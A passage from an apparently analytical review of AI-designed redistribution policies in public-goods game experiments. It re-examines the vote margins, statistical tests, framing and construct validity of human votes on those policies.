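The researchers also had to decide how many steps to train the policy before collecting more data. More steps take the policy further from the situations the virtual players have learned about, but fewer steps mean paying for more rounds of human data. They used 2,000 steps in each iteration except the last, which had 10,000.

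The player models predicted contributions less accurately as the policy changed. On contributions from the fourth iteration, the second model's error was 23.3 per cent on the paper's scale, and the third model's was 13.8 per cent. Balaguer and colleagues conclude that people changed their behaviour in response to the changing policy. That is plausible, but the numbers don't isolate this effect. The scale compares each model with one already trained on the data being predicted, which gives the comparison model an advantage. The third model had also learned from more people than the second, so it might have predicted better even if nobody's behaviour had changed.

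The final policy resembles HCRM, with a threshold below which contributions earn almost nothing. For example, in groups with tail endowments of 8, when a head player contributed nothing and the tail players contributed only two coins, her share of the fund fell from about 17 per cent in the fourth iteration to 6.1 per cent in the seventh. The learned policy is harsher than the liberal egalitarian policy on people who contribute a little, but not on those who contribute nothing, since the liberal egalitarian policy would have given them no share.

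HCMD-zero reached this policy without the hand-written voting formula and without training against the liberal egalitarian policy, which it later beat narrowly in a vote. So the threshold probably does not result from either the formula or that training. But both projects used the same game and similar networks, and the threshold could depend on those.

This method subjects people to unfinished policies, which the earlier one mostly avoids. In a coin game, a bad policy costs a player a little of her bonus, but Balaguer and colleagues warn that their method is suitable only where it is safe to experiment this way. They suggest that real applications might start from a policy trained in simulation.

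### Players who learn

HCMD-zero updates its players only when new human data arrive. Another approach is to simulate players who learn while the policy is in force. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that if the policy and the players keep adapting to each other at similar speeds, the policy always fits how people used to behave. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the policy stays fixed while four simulated players take ten learning steps, each trying to earn more. In the outer loop, the designer adjusts the policy based on the group's results over all ten steps, then starts again with new players. A policy scores well only if it leads players to contribute soon enough to benefit the group.

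The designer in *The Good Shepherd* maximises the players' average earnings instead of using votes. The researchers tested the policy on 236 groups of people with endowments in the ratio 10:5:4:3, and report that it produced higher earnings than equal sharing and the two proportional policies, as it had in simulation. Dropouts make this result less certain. When people left, the software made random moves in their place. The researchers later removed these moves, which made up 39 per cent of all responses, but the remaining players had already seen them and may have changed their own contributions because of them.

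The simulated players in *The Good Shepherd* were self-interested, like those used to train the rational mechanism. Such players may be realistic enough for training a policy to raise a group's earnings, but not for training one to win votes.

### Could language models stand in for the players?

Language models could make simulated players easier to build, because they might predict behaviour in a game nobody has collected data on. Manning and Horton tested this in *General Social Agents* (2026) with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They started with a game in which two people each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels, so the best request depends on what she expects the other player to ask for.

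The researchers wrote prompts telling the model to reason different numbers of steps ahead. They found the mixture of prompts that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in an earlier experiment, and checked it on two variants of the game. In four new games with 955 participants, this mixture's error was 53 to 73 per cent lower than that of GPT-4o without the added instructions.

For a larger test, Manning and Horton defined 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rules for earning it. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. On average, the prompted model assigned the choices people made 1.54 times as much probability as the unprompted model did, 1.38 times as much as game-theoretic equilibrium did, and 1.48 times as much as a standard economic model of people who reason only a few steps ahead. Because the games were a random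 sample, the researchers can generalise these averages to the full set, but not to other kinds of game.

One set of prompts told the model always to pick a particular number. The right mixture of these prompts reproduced the original data perfectly but did badly on the variants, because the model kept picking the same numbers after the rules had changed. Virtual players can fail in the same way if they learn how people behave under one policy and the designer then changes the policy. Koster and colleagues tested their virtual players on new people and some new endowments, but always in the same investment game.

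Manning and Horton's results don't yet show that language models could replace those virtual players. Their participants chose one number in a two-player game and had no chance to learn from the result. In the investment game, four people adjust their contributions over ten rounds and then vote. A language model would have to predict, for example, when a head player gives up on a policy that pays her too little, and whether the tail players then vote against it.

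## Which policies won, and how firm are the margins?

HCRM got more votes overall than each of the policies Koster and colleagues compared it with. Its leads over equal sharing and the libertarian policy are too large to attribute to chance. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian policy is small, and most of it comes from groups in which all four players had the same endowment.

| Rival | Groups | Votes for HCRM | Vote share |
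|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 194 | 513 of 776 | 66.1% |
| Libertarian | 185 | 450 of 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 442 | 951 of 1,768 | 53.8% |
| Rational mechanism | 184 | 421 of 736 | 57.2% |

These figures are sums of the votes that *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* lists for each endowment condition. The total for the liberal egalitarian contest differs from the published one, for reasons explained below.

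HCRM beat the first two rivals in all five endowment conditions. Its results against the rational mechanism, the policy trained on self-interested simulated players, were less consistent. HCRM got 194 of 296 votes (65.5 per cent) in groups whose tail players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 156 of 292 (53.4 per cent) where they had 2 or 4, and 71 of 148 (48.0 per cent) where everyone had 10. So the votes clearly show a benefit from training on imitations of people only in moderately unequal groups. That's a little surprising, because head players also stopped contributing under the rational mechanism in the most unequal groups.

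### 1,744 votes or 1,768?

Koster and colleagues report that the winning policy in the closest contest took 951 of 1,744 votes, or 54.5 per cent. The preprint gives the same total in its text, but the five conditions in its table add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8 per cent. The totals differ by 24 votes, or six groups.

The participant numbers support 1,768 over 1,744. The 2,508 players reported for the main experiment probably exclude the contest against equal sharing, and adding the 740 from the libertarian contest to 1,768 gives exactly 2,508. Adding them to 1,744 gives a total that is 24 short.

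The percentages in the journal article also favour it. Koster and colleagues give HCRM 64.5 per cent of the votes with equal endowments, 54.5 per cent with tail endowments of 6 and 8, and 47.4 per cent with tail endowments of 2 and 4. These percentages match the table's counts of 240 of 372, 377 of 692 and 334 of 704. If any of the three totals were smaller by even one group of four votes, and HCRM's votes stayed the same, its percentage would no longer match.

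HCRM wins either way, but its lead over an even split shrinks from 4.5 percentage points to 3.8. These margins are only arithmetic on the published figures. Counting the votes in the public dataset for *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* would show which is correct, though that count would also need to check the journal's *Publisher Correction* (2022) to the article.

The article also has smaller errors. It gives 513 votes out of 776 as 66.2 per cent, but the correct figure is 66.1. It gives the range of HCRM's share against equal sharing across conditions as 56.0 to 67.0 per cent, but the range in the table is 56.8 to 70.7. The range in the text can't be right if each condition had roughly a fifth of the votes, because the overall share could not have reached 66 per cent with one condition at 56 and the other four no higher than 67.

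### Where the lead over the liberal egalitarian policy comes from

In the closest contest, results differed widely between conditions, which the overall result does not show. The last column of the table shows how many votes above or below half HCRM received.

| Endowments | Votes for HCRM | Vote share | Compared with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 162 of 372 | 43.5% | −24 |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 172 of 332 | 51.8% | +6 |
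| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 191 of 328 | 58.2% | +27 |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 186 of 364 | 51.1% | +4 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 240 of 372 | 64.5% | +54 |
| All five | 951 of 1,768 | 53.8% | +67 |

HCRM got 67 votes more than half, and 54 of those 67 came from groups with equal endowments. In the four unequal conditions together, it got 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9 per cent), which is 13 more than half.

The equal groups are also an odd place to test HCRM against the liberal egalitarian policy, because in those groups the liberal egalitarian and libertarian policies are identical. When everyone has ten coins, paying people in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed is the same as paying them in proportion to the number of coins they contributed. Both formulas return 1.6 coins for each coin put in.

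When endowments were equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian contests were the same experiment run on different people. HCRM got 79 of 132 votes (59.8 per cent) in one and 240 of 372 (64.5 per cent) in the other. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size, so HCRM's popularity in equal groups appears solid. Over the two samples, it got 319 of 504 votes (63.3 per cent).

The headline share therefore depends on how many equal groups the researchers included. If *q* is the fraction of votes that come from equal groups, and the mix of unequal groups stays the same, HCRM's expected share in per cent is

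50.9 + 13.6 × *q*.

In the experiment, *q* was 0.21, which gives HCRM 53.8 per cent of the vote. Without any equal groups, the vote would have been close to a tie. With only the two most unequal conditions, HCRM would have lost with 47.4 per cent.

No mix of conditions is correct, but Koster and colleagues say they chose the endowments to match plausible real-world income distributions. Of the five conditions, only the four unequal ones fit that description, so 50.9 per cent is the more relevant number for a claim about how to share money in an unequal society.

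Some of the differences between conditions could be noise, such as the dip at 10, 8, 8, 8. But the gap between the most unequal groups and the equal ones is 21 percentage points, with 372 votes from each condition. Its standard error is about 3.6 points if the votes are independent, and would still be under 5 if they are moderately correlated.

### Four votes from one group

Votes from the same group probably aren't independent, because the four players went through the same 20 rounds. If the head player stopped contributing under one policy, everyone saw the fund shrink, and all four may have voted against that policy for the same reason. Their four votes would then provide less information than four votes from people in different groups.

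Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, written ρ. It is 0 if knowing how one member voted says nothing about how another member of the same group voted, and 1 if all members always vote alike. For groups of four, the variance of the overall vote share is larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + 3ρ.

The 3 is the number of other members in each player's group. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, the design effect would be 1.6. The 1,768 votes would then carry as much information as 1,105 independent ones, and the standard error would be about 26 per cent larger.

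For the whole contest against the liberal egalitarian policy, the 95 per cent confidence interval for HCRM's vote share is 51.5 to 56.1 per cent if the votes are treated as independent. With ρ at 0.2, it widens to 50.8 to 56.7 per cent. The interval would include 50 per cent only if ρ were above about 0.55, so HCRM's overall lead remains statistically significant unless the votes are strongly clustered. In the four unequal conditions, the interval is 48.3 to 53.6 per cent even without clustering, so HCRM's lead there is not statistically significant. In the other three contests, the interval stays above 52 per cent with ρ at 0.2.

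The error bars in the journal's charts are ordinary binomial standard errors, which ignore clustering. For their significance tests, though, Koster and colleagues used a permutation test that accounts for it. The test estimates how often HCRM would do this well if players had no preference between the policies. For each group, the software either keeps all four votes or swaps them all, with equal probability. A swap turns each vote for HCRM into a vote for its rival, and vice versa. A three-to-one vote for HCRM can become three to one against it, but never a two–two split, so the votes within each group stay as correlated as they were. The researchers repeated this process 10,000 times. The P value is the fraction of these shuffled elections in which HCRM got at least as many votes as it really did.

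They don't report ρ, but their P values allow a rough guess. For the whole liberal egalitarian contest they give P below 0.001. With 951 votes out of 1,768, a test that treats every vote as independent gives about 0.0008, which leaves very little room for clustering. If ρ had been 0.2, P would have been about 0.006. (If the test used only 1,744 votes, ρ could have been as high as 0.17.)

For the groups with tail endowments of 6 and 8, the printed P values are below 0.006, while a test that treats votes as independent gives about 0.01. Correcting for clustering should raise P if players in the same group tend to vote alike. It lowers P if they disagree more often than chance would predict, which is quite possible when a policy takes money from one player and gives it to the other three. So if the printed values are right, clustering did little to weaken these results. Someone could calculate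 ρ, the within-group correlation of votes, directly from the dataset.

### A test that looks for a win

The published test is one-tailed, meaning it counts only the shuffled elections in which HCRM did at least as well as in the real one. This makes sense if the only question is whether HCRM won. But if HCRM does badly in the real election, it does at least as well in nearly every shuffled one, so P is close to 1. Heavy defeats, narrow defeats and ties therefore all count as "not significant".

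In the most unequal conditions, the pooled groups with tail endowments of 2 and 4, HCRM got 47.4 per cent of the votes. Koster and colleagues report P = 0.897 for this share and conclude that there was no reliable difference and that the liberal egalitarian policy was an equally good alternative. The preprint gives P = 0.19 for the same share, which is about what a two-tailed test would give. (If P is 0.897 for a win, it is about 0.103 for a loss, and doubling that gives 0.21.) The evidence against HCRM in these groups is therefore weak, but a reader who sees only 0.897 might think there is none. Failing to find a difference also doesn't show that the two policies are equally popular.

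Pooling the two conditions also hides a difference between them. HCRM got 51.8 per cent of the votes with tail endowments of 4 but 43.5 per cent with tail endowments of 2. A two-tailed test on the second result gives P of about 0.015 if the votes are treated as independent, or about 0.05 if ρ is 0.2.

Those numbers somewhat overstate the evidence for a loss, because they come from the worst of five results. Multiplying the first P value by five, a standard correction for picking out one result of five, gives about 0.07. But the researchers had some reason to expect a poor result here. In simulations mentioned in the preprint, the liberal egalitarian policy was the best one for these endowments, although the virtual players narrowly favoured HCRM when they voted between the two. HCRM probably did lose in the most unequal groups, but one more experiment with those endowments could easily change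 that judgement.

### Votes won and groups won

Koster and colleagues don't report how many groups preferred HCRM, and the pooled vote percentages are consistent with a wide range of counts.

In the liberal egalitarian contest, 442 groups cast 951 votes for HCRM, an average of 2.15 votes out of four. That total doesn't determine how many groups HCRM won. If it had received exactly three votes in 317 groups and none in the other 125, it would have won a majority in 72 per cent of groups. If it had received all four votes in 169 groups, three in another, and one in each of the remaining 272, it would have lost in 62 per cent.

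Neither extreme is likely. If each player had voted independently, with a 53.8 per cent chance of choosing HCRM, it would have had a majority in about 37 per cent of groups, tied in another 37 per cent and lost in 26 per cent. The P values suggest little clustering, so the real figures may be close to these. On these estimates HCRM would have won more groups than it lost, but most groups would not have given it a majority, which is rather different from the impression given by "won the majority vote".

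The distinction had no effect on the bonus rounds, because a lottery settled those, but it would matter if each group chose its own policy by majority vote.

### HCRM against human referees

The baseline policies are simple formulas, so Koster and colleagues also asked whether people could do better by dividing the fund themselves. They recruited 61 people who had played the game before and trained them as referees for up to an hour. The referees read a tutorial, took a 14-question multiple-choice quiz, and practised on three ten-round games with virtual players. After each game they learned how many virtual votes they had won. Those votes came from simulated contests against HCRM, though the referees didn't know this. They did the real task the same day or the next, after another quiz and a five-round refresher. They averaged 94.6 per cent on the second quiz, so they understood the game.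 They earned £2 for every real vote they won.

Each referee then handled ten rounds for a new group of four, with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the group played another ten rounds under HCRM. Koster and colleagues chose these endowments because they were among the hardest for HCRM. They decided against 10, 2, 2 and 2 partly because tail players with two coins have few choices.

HCRM got 62.4 per cent of the votes according to the journal article and 63.3 per cent according to the preprint. Neither percentage is a possible share of the 219 votes that the preprint reports, since 137 votes would be 62.6 per cent and 138 would be 63.0. Both figures may instead be averages of the vote shares in the separate games. The clearest result is from the 43 games that all four players finished, in which HCRM got 107 of 172 votes (62.2 per cent). The researchers used a binomial test, which treats votes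 as independent, and got P below 0.002. If votes in the same game were correlated with ρ at 0.2, P would be about 0.01, so HCRM's lead over the referees would still be statistically significant.

The referees' main weakness was that their payouts depended too little on what people had contributed. They gave the head player a low payout less often than HCRM did, and they didn't reward tail players enough for giving most of the little they had. Speed doesn't seem to explain the result, because slower referees did not get significantly fewer votes than faster ones.

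Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong baseline because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. Unlike HCRM, the referees could also remember how each player had behaved in earlier rounds. But the referees had three practice games and a refresher, while HCRM had trained on about five million games. They also had to divide the money by hand under time pressure, and could not work out a rule in advance, test it and revise it.

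The liberal egalitarian policy is a better comparison. With the same endowments, it held HCRM to 51.8 per cent of the votes. Nobody ran a contest between that policy and the referees, but the two results suggest that it would have beaten them too. The referee experiment shows that HCRM wins more votes than briefly trained people who improvise, but people may still be able to design a policy as popular as HCRM with these endowments, since the liberal egalitarian policy came very close.

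### Has anyone repeated the contest?

The closest test to a replication is that of HCMD-zero, the policy trained in elections against copies of itself. Balaguer and colleagues had new players vote between it and the liberal egalitarian policy under the same five endowment conditions. HCMD-zero got 54.3 per cent of the votes, with P below 0.06 after correcting for correlated votes within groups. That narrowly misses the usual cut-off of 0.05, although the abstract states without qualification that participants preferred the policy.

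Balaguer and colleagues don't say how many people voted. If P was just under 0.06, the result would correspond to about 480 independent votes in a two-tailed test, or about 330 in a one-tailed test. The test was therefore probably much smaller than the 2022 contest it resembles, and a P value above 0.05 is only weak evidence against the policy. They also report that HCMD-zero got at least half the votes at every endowment level, so HCRM's poor result in the most unequal groups did not recur. But HCMD-zero is a different policy, and each endowment level can have had only a fraction of a modest total.

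The overall share was similar in the two studies, at 53.8 and 54.3 per cent, which makes a small average lead over the liberal egalitarian policy more believable than either study would alone. But the studies are not independent checks, because largely the same people at the same company ran both, using the same game and similar networks. Tacchetti and colleagues discuss this line of work in their 2025 review, but several of them took part in the original experiments. No published reanalysis of the votes or replication by an outside team has come to light.

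To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true vote share of 54 per cent with a two-tailed test, an outside team would need about 1,225 independent votes, or 306 groups. If votes within a group were correlated at ρ = 0.2, it would need 490 groups, slightly more than the 442 in the original contest. Detecting a true share of 51 per cent, roughly what HCRM got in the unequal groups, would take about 4,900 groups even if votes within groups were independent.

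## What does a vote for a policy measure?

A player may vote for HCRM because it paid her more than its rival did, made the whole group richer, or seemed fairer. She may also have understood it better, or the other three players may have been more generous while it was in force. A measure has construct validity if it captures what it is meant to measure. A vote share has construct validity as a measure of people's values only if people vote for what they think is right, and not just for what pays them.

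### What predicted the votes in 2022

Koster and colleagues looked for the voters' reasons with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each of several quantities changes the probability of a vote. The equation in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* is

log-odds of voting for HCRM = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × relative payout + *b*₂ × coins paid out + *b*₃ × group contributions.

Relative payout is a player's payout from the fund divided by her endowment. Each quantity is the total for the ten rounds under HCRM minus the total under the rival policy. The constant, *b*₀, estimates how people would vote if the two policies were equal on all three quantities.

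The table gives t values, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The last column, calculated from the vote counts, gives the t value the constant would have if it were the only term in the equation.

| Rival | Relative payout | Coins paid out | Group contributions | Constant | Constant alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
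| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 8.8 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.7 | 5.57 | 5.8 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.5 | 3.21 | 3.2 |
| Rational mechanism | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 | 1.81 | 3.9 |

Relative payout is the only quantity that predicts votes reliably in all four contests. The preprint also calls it the strongest predictor in all four, but the number of coins paid out has a larger t value in the contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies. The two quantities are hard to tell apart because, for head players and for everyone in equal groups, relative payout is the number of coins divided by ten. Only tail players with smaller endowments provide evidence about which one matters.

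Koster and colleagues conclude that players judged a policy's generosity by comparing their payout with their endowment. That could reflect a sense of fairness, but it could also result from how the researchers converted coins into money. They made each coin worth more in groups that received fewer of them. If the exchange rate was exactly inverse to the group's total endowment, a coin was worth 2.5 times as much in a group with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins as in a group where all four players had 10. Counting coins therefore understates the money at stake in the poorer groups, and dividing by the endowment partly corrects for this. As a result, players who cared only about how many pounds they earned could appear to care about relative payouts.

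Like the formula for the virtual players' votes, the equation leaves out the coins players keep. Under the libertarian policy, a player who contributes 5 of her 10 coins gets 8 back and ends with 13. If she contributes all 10, she gets 16 back and ends with 16. Her payout doubles, but her earnings rise by less than a quarter. So a player who trusted a policy more and contributed more under it could have a much higher payout without being much richer. Some of the link between payouts and votes may arise because players who like a policy contribute more and therefore get higher payouts.

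The group's prosperity had no detectable influence of its own on votes. Every coin contributed adds 0.6 coins to what the four players have between them, so total contributions exactly measure how much richer the group became. None of the four t values for contributions reaches 2, and three are slightly negative. Among players with equal payouts, those whose group did better under HCRM were no more likely to vote for it. This does not mean that players were indifferent to whether the fund collapsed, since a collapse would also cut their own payouts, which the equation already includes. The researchers also tried adding inequality and the other players' payouts, but these versions fitted the votes less well.

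The constants are the most interesting part of the table. Against equal sharing, HCRM's lead disappears once the equation takes payouts into account, so people seem to have voted for HCRM because it paid them more. Against the rational mechanism, about half of the t value disappears. Against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies, almost none of it does. In those two contests, payouts help to predict which players voted for HCRM but explain very little of why it won. (This comparison is rough, because adding terms to the equation also changes how precisely it estimates the constant.)

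Koster and colleagues attribute the remaining preference to variables they did not model, and say that players' answers to the debriefing questions account for some of it. It may reflect a concern for fairness or approval of how HCRM treats free riders, but it may also reflect self-interest that the equation did not include, such as a desire to keep more coins.

### What players said about the two policies

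Participants who picked HCRM in answer to a debriefing question were more likely to have voted for it. This held, with t values above 4, for every question except the one about leniency. The question about which referee would lead to "you individually doing better" was by far the strongest predictor, with a t value of about 26. The preprint concludes that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

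That t value is far larger than any for actual payouts. One reason may be a larger sample, since the researchers report only one figure and so seem to have pooled all four contests. But combining the four t values for relative payout in the usual way gives only about 7. Players' opinions about which policy was better for them therefore predicted their votes much better than their actual payouts did.

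The question was about the future, so players may have been thinking about how well they could do now that they had learned how a policy worked. They may also have been justifying their votes, since someone who has just voted for referee A has an obvious reason to say that A is better for her. The same applies to the questions about fairness and collaboration, so we cannot tell from these answers whether players voted for HCRM because they found it fair or called it fair to justify their vote.

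The answers about transparency suggest that some of this did happen. Players rated HCRM as more transparent and predictable than equal sharing, even though equal sharing is the simplest of the policies and they had already played ten practice rounds under it. Koster and colleagues call this result perhaps incongruous. Players may have rated the referee they liked higher on every question. Or they may have been thinking of their own payouts, which under equal sharing depend mostly on what three strangers do. Either way, the ratings are a poor measure of how well players understood the rules.

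Each group stayed together for both policies, which limits the effect of luck with the other players, since an unusually generous group was generous under both. Players could still behave differently from one block to the next. The first votes in the HCMD-zero study could reflect only such differences, because both games used the same policy. Sometimes a group's members received the same payoffs under both policies. For example, if four players with ten coins each always contribute everything, each gets 16 coins a round under HCRM and under all three policies written by people. Random differences in behaviour make individual votes harder to interpret and pull vote shares towards 50 per cent, but they do not favour either policy.

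### When the policy that earns most is not the favourite

If people vote mainly to increase their own earnings, an AI trained to maximise earnings should produce a popular policy. The 2025 experiments by Koster and colleagues, with 4,952 participants in all, provide some evidence on this, although the participants did not vote.

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units, which they see as flowers in a field. In each round a policy, called the "manager", offers some of the flowers to each player. Players keep part of what they receive and return the rest, which grows by 40 per cent. The pool holds at most 200 units and cannot recover once empty. Games in the first three experiments lasted 40 rounds, but players did not know this, and their bonus depended on a randomly chosen stopping point.

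Suppose the manager offers each player 50 flowers. If everyone returns about 71 per cent, the pool grows back to 200, and each player can keep 14.3 flowers a round indefinitely. If one player keeps all 50, the pool falls to 150, leaving less to share in the next round. If all four keep everything, the game ends after one round.

The researchers compared three simple policies with a network trained on virtual players to maximise the total that the four players kept. The equal policy divided the pool into four equal offers. The proportional policy made each player an offer in proportion to what they had returned in the previous round, so anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on. The mixed policy averaged the two.

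In the first experiment, 40 groups played under each policy. The pool lasted to the end in 5 per cent of groups under the equal policy, 30 per cent under the mixed policy, 60 per cent under the proportional policy and 65 per cent under the network. All four players were still taking part in just over half of the network groups that lasted, but in none of the proportional ones. Players under the network kept about two and a half times as much in total as those under the proportional policy, and the money was spread more equally, with a Gini coefficient of a little over 0.2 instead of nearly 0.4.

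The network made more equal offers when the pool was full and harsher ones when it was low. It often cut off players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to bring them back. The researchers copied the link between pool size and equality in a simple policy that mixes equal and proportional offers. The weight on equal offers is (pool ÷ 200)²². With a full pool, the offers are completely equal. The weight falls to 32 per cent at 190 flowers and below 1 per cent at 160, so players have to restore the pool almost completely before those who returned little get much again.

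In the second experiment, the simple policy and the network produced similar total earnings, but the simple policy spread them more equally. For the third experiment, the researchers retrained the network on more data and ran 80 groups under each policy. The new network produced higher total earnings, but the simple policy again spread earnings more equally.

Players then rated the manager they had just played under on eight statements, using a five-point scale. The simple policy scored higher on fairness, clarity and encouraging cooperation. Players seemed to value equality or clarity more than money.

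However, they could have preferred the simple policy for selfish reasons. Suppose four players earn 40, 20, 20 and 20 coins under one policy and 24 each under another. The first policy produces 100 coins and the second only 96, but three of the four players earn more under the second. When a policy raises the total mainly by making a few people richer, most players can dislike it without caring about anybody else's earnings.

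The descriptions players read are a more serious problem. Players under the simple policy read how its offers depended on the size of the pool and on what each player had returned, while those under the network read only its goal, in a message that Koster and colleagues call "intentionally less informative". This difference probably helps explain why players found the simple policy easier to understand. It may have affected the fairness ratings too, because a player who suddenly receives no flowers can see the reason only under the simple policy.

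Each player also played under only one manager, so nobody compared the two, and rated it after a single game. In a fourth experiment, groups played three games in a row under the retrained network, and their total earnings rose from the first game to the third, so players might have rated it differently once they knew it better. No groups played under the simple policy knowing only its goal, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the policy from the effect of its description. People liked a more equal policy that they understood, but the ratings can't establish how much of this was due to equality.

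### Choosing without knowing one's own position

Voters in the 2022 game knew what position they would have after the vote. A head player knew she would still receive ten coins a round, and a tail player with two coins knew he would still receive two. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in society, so that they cannot tailor the principles to suit themselves.

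Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this in five online studies, with 2,101 participants after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, from fields with very different numbers of trees. In four of the studies, participants believed that the other three members were people, but they were computer programs. Each participant chose the principle that an AI assistant would follow when helping with the harvest. It could help the players with the worst fields, or collect as many trees as possible by helping those with the best ones. Participants in the control condition knew their field when they chose, while the others learned it only afterwards.

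In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil (95 per cent confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Two larger, preregistered studies found smaller effects, with odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. An odds ratio of 2.6 would raise a share of 50 per cent to 72 per cent. Knowing their own position therefore considerably affects which principle people choose, which is a reason to expect that it also affected the votes on HCRM.

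The researchers then randomly assigned participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again in a hypothetical next round. The answers are informative when repeating the choice would now cost the participant money. In such cases in the second study, 66 per cent of people who had chosen to help the worst-off from behind the veil kept that principle, compared with 30 per cent in the control condition. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, 29 per cent behind the veil and 33 per cent in the control condition kept theirs. This suggests that some people keep a principle when it no longer benefits them, at least when no real money is at stake.

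People behind the veil don't know their position, but they still have something at stake. They might end up with the worst field, so they can choose to help the worst-off as insurance. Weidinger and colleagues argue that fairness mattered more. In their first study, attitudes to risk explained 6.5 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, and someone who has chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally mention fairness. The debriefing questions in the 2022 study have the same weakness.

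Participants in the fourth study knew that the other group members were programs, so no other person could gain or lose. The veil still raised the odds of helping the worst-off by a factor of 4.5, with a wide confidence interval. Participants seem to have been insuring themselves against being the worst-off, or acting from a habit of fairness, more than showing concern for others in the group. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect on the choice. Players in the 2022 game also knew the policies only by letters, so hiding their positions might not have been enough to make them vote on principle.

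An impartial spectator, who divides other people's money and gains nothing from the result, does not need insurance. Aguiar, Becker and Miller compared impartial spectators with involved spectators and with people behind a veil. Weidinger and colleagues cite this experiment among those suggesting that the veil affects choices mainly through attitudes to risk. The 2022 study had no impartial spectators. The human referees came closest, since they divided coins they could not keep, but they earned £2 for every vote they won. Their divisions therefore show what they thought would be popular, which may differ from what they thought was fair.

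### Can people put their preferences into words?

Asking voters for their reasons would be one way to separate interests from values, if people can state their preferences accurately. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested how accurately people state their preferences between lotteries. Their 267 participants each made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received the written instructions. Both then predicted that participant's choices in 13 new pairs.

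The copy of the model given a participant's past choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the copy given the participant's written instructions was right 71 per cent of the time. With no information about the person, the model was right 65 per cent of the time. Two past choices were enough to match the written instructions, provided they came from the harder questions. The problem seems to be how participants write instructions, because when Claude wrote them from a participant's 13 choices, the predictions were right 73 per cent of the time, about as often as with the choices themselves.

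Participants were also poor judges of which method suited them. They had to pick one of the two copies to act for them. When the copies differed in accuracy, only 56 per cent picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing.

This modestly supports Koster and colleagues' decision to rely on choices. The gap is only three percentage points, and it comes from lotteries, where nobody else's money is involved and people have little reason to pretend. When people divide money with others, they may want to appear more generous than they are, and Ellis and Huang note that stated and revealed preferences could diverge in this case. The test also favours choices by design, because it scores both methods on how well they predict further choices. If a person writes that she wants to take fewer risks but then takes them anyway, the test treats her description as inaccurate,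 even if she would endorse it on reflection.

A vote also contains much less information than 13 choices. A tail player who contributed everything may vote for the liberal egalitarian policy over the libertarian one because she believes effort should count for more than wealth, or because it paid her 8.8 coins a round instead of 6.4. One vote cannot distinguish between these reasons.

### Interest or value?

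There is a strong case that the votes measure players' self-interest. Payouts predicted votes in every contest, the group's prosperity did not predict them separately, and players' opinions about their own gain predicted them best. Players voted this way even though voting on principle would have cost them little, about 1 per cent of their earnings in the earlier worked example. They might vote for their own gain even more when they have more money at stake.

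If people vote out of self-interest, their votes are still useful because they show which policy most people expect to do well under, and doing well for most people is a reasonable thing to want from a policy. But the vote share is then closer to a count of winners and losers than to a judgement about justice. It depends on how many people the experiment puts in each position, and with three tail players to every head player, it mostly reflects how tail players fared.

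Payouts don't fully explain the votes, which suggests that players' values also matter. HCRM's lead over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian policies barely shrinks when the regression accounts for payouts. Those are the two rivals with a serious claim to fairness, since both pay people for what they contribute. Players who thought HCRM was fairer were also more likely to vote for it. The veil-of-ignorance studies show that some people stick to a principle even when it would leave them worse off, so at least some players probably voted on principle too.

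Self-interest is the best single explanation of how individual players voted, but it does not explain why HCRM beat its two strongest rivals among the policies written by people. Something else contributed to those wins. Fairness is a plausible explanation, but the study did not isolate its effect. The evidence also does not show what share of a vote reflects self-interest.

Votes against the voter's own interest would be the best evidence of values. In the worked round, the head player ended with 13.0 coins under the libertarian policy and 9.4 under the liberal egalitarian one. If she voted for the liberal egalitarian policy, she would give up an average of 3.6 coins over the four bonus rounds, which would be hard to call self-interest. The public dataset contains the votes and the earnings, so anyone could count how often players voted for the policy that had earned them less. A new experiment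 could go further by reassigning the endowments at random after the vote, so that players would not know while voting whether they would receive ten coins or two.

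## How much does presentation change the vote?

A player's vote may also depend on how the software presented the two policies. A framing effect occurs when people choose differently because the same options are presented differently. Koster and colleagues published no votes from a version of the game with different screens or wording, so their data can't show how large any framing effect was. The evidence consists of the game's screens, one check that the researchers describe briefly, and experiments on other games.

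### Equal sharing as the starting point

When a referee took over after the practice rounds, the results screen still showed an equal split, under the heading "original project earnings". A second panel showed what each player got after the referee's changes. According to *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, this framed the referees' actions as an intervention on a default.

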